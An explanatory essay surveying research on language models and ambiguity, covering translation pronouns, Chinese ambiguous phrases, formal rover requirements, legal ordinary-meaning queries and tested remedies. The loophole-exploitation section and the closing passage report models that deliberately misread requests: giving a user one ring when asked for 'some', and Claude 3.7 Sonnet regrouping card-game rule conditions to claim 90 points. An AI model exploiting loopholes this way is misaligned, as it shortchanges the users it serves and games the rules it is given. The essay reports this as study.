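A single wrong pronoun hardly changes such a score, so the score may be a poor measure of how well a system uses context. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers had assumed, without testing it, that giving an evaluator the whole document makes the evaluation document-level. Mohammed and Niculae also checked pronouns directly, using film subtitles. EuroLLM chose the right German pronoun 29.7% of the time without the earlier sentences and 29.6% with them. A much smaller system, which the researchers had trained specifically to translate with earlier sentences, improved from 41.7% to 56.2%, so those sentences contained useful information that EuroLLM mostly failed to use.

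The researchers also replaced the noun that the pronoun referred to with one of a different gender. A model that took the gender from that noun should then have got most of the original pronouns wrong, but EuroLLM's score fell only to 21.8%. However, EuroLLM's general quality score on the subtitles dropped from 61.5 to 43.7 when it received the earlier sentences, so it had trouble with more than the pronouns. Most of the nine models also derive from Llama 2, a 2023 model, and GPT-4o's results suggest that stronger models do better.

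### Eighteen kinds of Chinese ambiguity

Sometimes the source text has no earlier sentence that could help resolve an ambiguity. The Chinese phrase 保护主人的猫 consists of "protect", "owner", a linking particle and "cat". It can mean "the cat that protects its owner" or "protect the owner's cat", and someone translating it into English has to choose one.

In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mo, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a test from 18 grammatical patterns that can be ambiguous, such as the one in "imported aircraft engine", where either the engine or the aircraft may be imported. They wrote a few examples of each pattern, had language models generate more, and filtered the results with a parser and DeepSeek-R1. Two annotators then reviewed the sentences that DeepSeek-R1 had labelled ambiguous. The final set has 2,414 ambiguous and 3,298 unambiguous items,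 most very short.

The researchers first asked 12 models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3 families whether each item was ambiguous. Accuracy ranged from 43% to 63%. Always answering "no" would have scored 58%, and only two models beat that. When asked which of two sentences was more ambiguous, the models scored between 51% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. Larger and newer models did no better.

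Many models favoured one answer. Step-by-step reasoning made the answers more balanced and improved the comparisons, but it lowered most models' accuracy on the yes-or-no question. Mo and colleagues read the reasoning of Qwen3 32B and found three typical errors. Sometimes the model missed the second reading, and sometimes it attributed the ambiguity to something irrelevant, such as "scientific evidence" being a broad concept. In other cases it identified both readings but answered that the phrase was unambiguous because one was less natural. Whether this last case is an error depends partly on the definition of "ambiguous", since a phrase whose second reading is unlikely is clear enough for most purposes.

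The researchers then sampled 50 English translations of each item from 11 models and had a classifier group them by meaning. From the share *p* of translations in each group they computed

semantic entropy = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

which is 0 if all 50 translations mean the same and grows as the meanings spread out. Every model had a higher average for ambiguous items than for unambiguous ones. In the base version of Qwen2.5 7B the averages were 1.61 and 1.31, and in the instruction-tuned version 0.44 and 0.38. So most of the base model's variety also appears when there is only one reading, and can't come from the ambiguity. Instruction tuning removed most of the variety of both kinds.

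The phrase about the cat is a clear case. The table gives the share of translations that meant "the cat that protects its owner".

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 36% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 14B | 4% | 0% |

The two smaller tuned models always chose one reading, and the two larger ones always chose the other. A user of any of them would get a confident English phrase with no hint of an alternative. Mo and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning amplifies a preference for the dominant reading. That fits the larger models, but the smaller base models were almost evenly split, giving "protect the owner's cat" 42% and 46% of the time, and after tuning they always chose the opposite reading from the larger models.

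Models' tendency to choose a familiar reading is easier to see in 保护的是弱者, which can mean that the weak are being protected or that the weak are doing the protecting. All eight models in the comparison gave the first meaning in at least 92% of their translations and never gave the second. In a sentence with the same pattern but with "help" and "that old man", the models disagreed about whether the old man was the helper. Mo and colleagues attribute the difference to people writing about protecting the weak far more often than about the weak protecting anyone.

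That is a sensible default without context, and Mo and colleagues collected no human translations to show that people would do otherwise. It becomes a mistake when the preceding text is about something like villagers who defended a castle. Mo and colleagues didn't test whether adding a sentence like that beforehand would change the translation.

### Requirements for a team of rovers

An engineer who wants a computer to check a design must state the requirement as a formula, and a formula has one meaning. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* uses the requirement "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". Its formulas come from a logic in which ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G *p* means that the group A has a strategy that keeps *p* true forever, whatever anyone outside the group does. In simplified notation, the two readings for three rovers are:

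each alone: ⟨⟨Rover 1⟩⟩ G safe₁ ∧ ⟨⟨Rover 2⟩⟩ G safe₂ ∧ ⟨⟨Rover 3⟩⟩ G safe₃

as a team: ⟨⟨Rover 1, Rover 2, Rover 3⟩⟩ G safe

Suppose Rover 2 can block Rover 1's only path around a crater. The rovers can stay safe as a team because Rover 2 can agree to keep out of the way, so the second formula is true. But Rover 1 can't guarantee its own safety, so the first formula is false. If the engineer meant the first formula and the software checks the second, the design passes, and the problem appears when Rover 2 breaks down and blocks the path.

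"A hazardous area" also has the scope ambiguity from the earlier example, since it could mean a separate area for each rover or one area for all of them. An engineer would almost certainly want the rovers to avoid every hazardous area, but under either reading, a rover could meet the requirement by staying out of one crater and driving into the next.

The researchers tested models on 218 requirements, 31 of which had two readings. For those 31, they counted an answer as correct only if it included both readings. The six best set-ups were right on 85% to 88% of the requirements with one reading, but on only 27% to 68% of those with two, even though the prompt told them to write out every admissible reading. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the ambiguous requirements. The most common errors were giving only one formula and merging the two. With 31 items, each figure could be off by about 17 points,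 so the ranking means little, but the drop is large for every model. The software that receives the formulas rejects malformed ones but can't detect a well-formed formula for the wrong reading.

### When the other reading is more convenient

In the examples so far, the model gains nothing from a misreading. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a reason to misread. The system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before a user's message, instructed the model to keep as many gold rings (or other objects) as it could, but also to comply with the user. The user then asked for "some" of them. Llama 3.1 70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash often did the same. It made no difference whether the model had 10 objects or 10,000, or whether they were cheap or expensive.

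When the researchers asked separately whether the user wanted one object or more than one, both models answered "more than one" every time. In its written reasoning, Llama also described "some" as open to interpretation, then chose the smallest quantity that would satisfy the request. Choi and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

A second set of scenarios used a genuine structural ambiguity. Suppose a client pays 30% tax if he "lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity", and 10% otherwise. He is unmarried, lives in New York and has donated. If "lives in Texas and is married" belongs together, the donation alone is enough and he pays 30%. If "is married or has donated" belongs together, he also has to live in Texas, so he pays 10%. The researchers repeated each case with the percentages swapped, so that a model with a fixed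 reading would score in the middle on average, and only one that switched readings to suit its goal would do better. They also used card games with the same kind of rule, where the goal was to score as many points as possible.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited these rules the most, followed by Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, though even Claude was far from doing so every time. The card games are better evidence than the tax cases, where many models predicted that the government would *prefer* the lower payment, so there was less of a conflict to exploit. Some of them cited the economic theory that high rates can reduce revenue. In the games, all three models correctly predicted that the opponent would want them to score less.

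A third test used 36 short stories by other researchers. In one, someone asks the model to put "some paper" in the printer, and the model can exploit a loophole by adding a single sheet. The models that had kept the rings also tended to choose such loopholes, whether the request came from a boss, a colleague or a subordinate.

How bad this is depends partly on whether the system prompt, which told the model to hold on to the rings, should take priority over the user's request. Either way, it is a different fault from missing the intended reading. More context would help a model that misses that reading, but Llama could already identify it, so a developer would do better to change the conflicting goal, or the user to ask for ten rings. An easy way to tell the two faults apart, used by Choi and colleagues, is to ask the model in a separate conversation what the user wanted.

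### Asking a model what a law or contract means

A family sued a contractor over an in-ground trampoline he had installed, and his insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". It was unclear whether installing a trampoline counted as landscaping, a word that, like "bald", is more vague than ambiguous. American judges often decide such questions by ordinary meaning, the way an ordinary speaker would understand the words. In this case, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" and discussed their answers in a concurring opinion.

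Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested whether models give stable answers about insurance coverage. They gave 138 invented disputes to 15 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and worded each question in nine ways. Some wordings asked whether the policyholder, John, was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes", and others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was, or was not, covered. All nine wordings led to the same conclusion in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. Changing "do you agree that John is covered" to "do you agree that John is not covered" shifted the share of disputes that Llama 70B decided in the policyholder's favour by about 45 percentage points. A party to a lawsuit could keep rewording a question until a model gave the answer they wanted.

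The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the models look worse than they are. Some wordings, such as "do you disagree that John is not covered", are hard for people too, and one dissenting answer in nine breaks unanimity. Many of the models are also small or had no instruction tuning, and six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 was much more consistent, reaching the same conclusion on at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 disputes (91%), but that is still not consistent enough for a close case.

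The researchers also compared the models' answers with those of about 1,340 people. About 30 people judged each dispute. GPT-4 came closest when asked the plain yes-or-no question, accounting for 60% of the variation in how many people said "covered". It matched the majority in 83% of disputes, using a cut-off the researchers chose to best fit the human answers. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. In one dispute, an artist fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured "covered", but only 17% of people agreed.

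The case for using models is more modest than its critics sometimes suggest. Newsom noted that models learn from a "mind-bogglingly enormous amount" of text, from literature to comment threads, and so may reflect how people ordinarily use words. In a later case about whether pointing a gun at someone "physically restrained" them, he described models as a supplement to dictionaries. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel argue that a model needs only to be harder to misuse than the alternatives. That is a fair standard, but the study doesn't test it, because it gives no figure for how often a judge with a dictionary matches the majority. Larger models also fit the human answers better, and the study tested no models from 2026.

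Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, raise a different objection. A court has to give its reasons and the losing side can appeal, but a model's answer has no accountable author and tends to look final. Because so many people consult the same systems, one model's choice of meaning can also spread widely. They mention an Iowa school district that used ChatGPT in 2023 to decide which library books depicted "sex acts". They offer an argument rather than measurements, but it would hold even for a model that matched the majority every time. Such a model would still give a judge a single "yes", where asking thirty people would show how they split, such as 17% to 83%.

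### Remedies that researchers have tested

Letting a model reason before it answers is the most common remedy, and its effects vary. The table shows the share of French pronoun items that four models got right in Ataee and colleagues' final test, with a simple prompt and with instructions to reason step by step. It also shows results from a similar test in which the model had to reuse the French word already chosen for a repeated English word.

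| Model | Pronoun: simple | Pronoun: reasoning | Repeated word: simple | Repeated word: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 97% | 94% | 96% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 88% | 94% | 91% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91% | 84% | 92% | 94% |
| Phi-4 | 90% | 87% | 89% | 92% |

Ataee and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps the strongest models most. This fits their other experiment, in which the models wrote the translations themselves, better than it fits the table. In that experiment, reasoning brought the GPT models' output closer to the reference wording, while most of the weakest models got worse. In the table, only GPT-4o improved on pronouns. Each test had 100 items, so a change of two or three points could be due to chance.

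Examples and extra training had much larger effects on the formal requirements. Seven worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 69% to 86%. Qwen-Coder 7B, a small open model, went from 30% to 84% after fine-tuning on 765 requirements. Those gains come mostly from learning the notation, since most requirements in the test have only one reading. The fine-tuned model scored 63% on the 31 with two readings, but the researchers didn't publish its score on them before training.

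More context barely improved EuroLLM's German pronouns, and in the word-sense tests the neighbouring sentences raised scores by less than a point. Context helped the small translation system a lot because that system had been trained to use it. Clarifying questions reduce wrong assumptions but make conversations longer.

Stating the intended reading is the obvious remedy, but it has the least direct evidence behind it. The closest evidence is that Llama 3 70B did better on the word-sense tests when the prompt listed the possible senses. In the loophole study, when the facts of a case made both readings of a rule lead to the same result, the larger models applied the rule correctly more than 90% of the time. That suggests they would also follow a rule with only one reading, but Choi and colleagues didn't test this by rewording the rules.

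Reasoning can also make a loophole easier to find. In one card game, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first read the rules in a way that made its card worth 10 points. Because its instructions were to score as high as possible, it then looked for another way to group the conditions, found one that made the card worth 90, and claimed that score.
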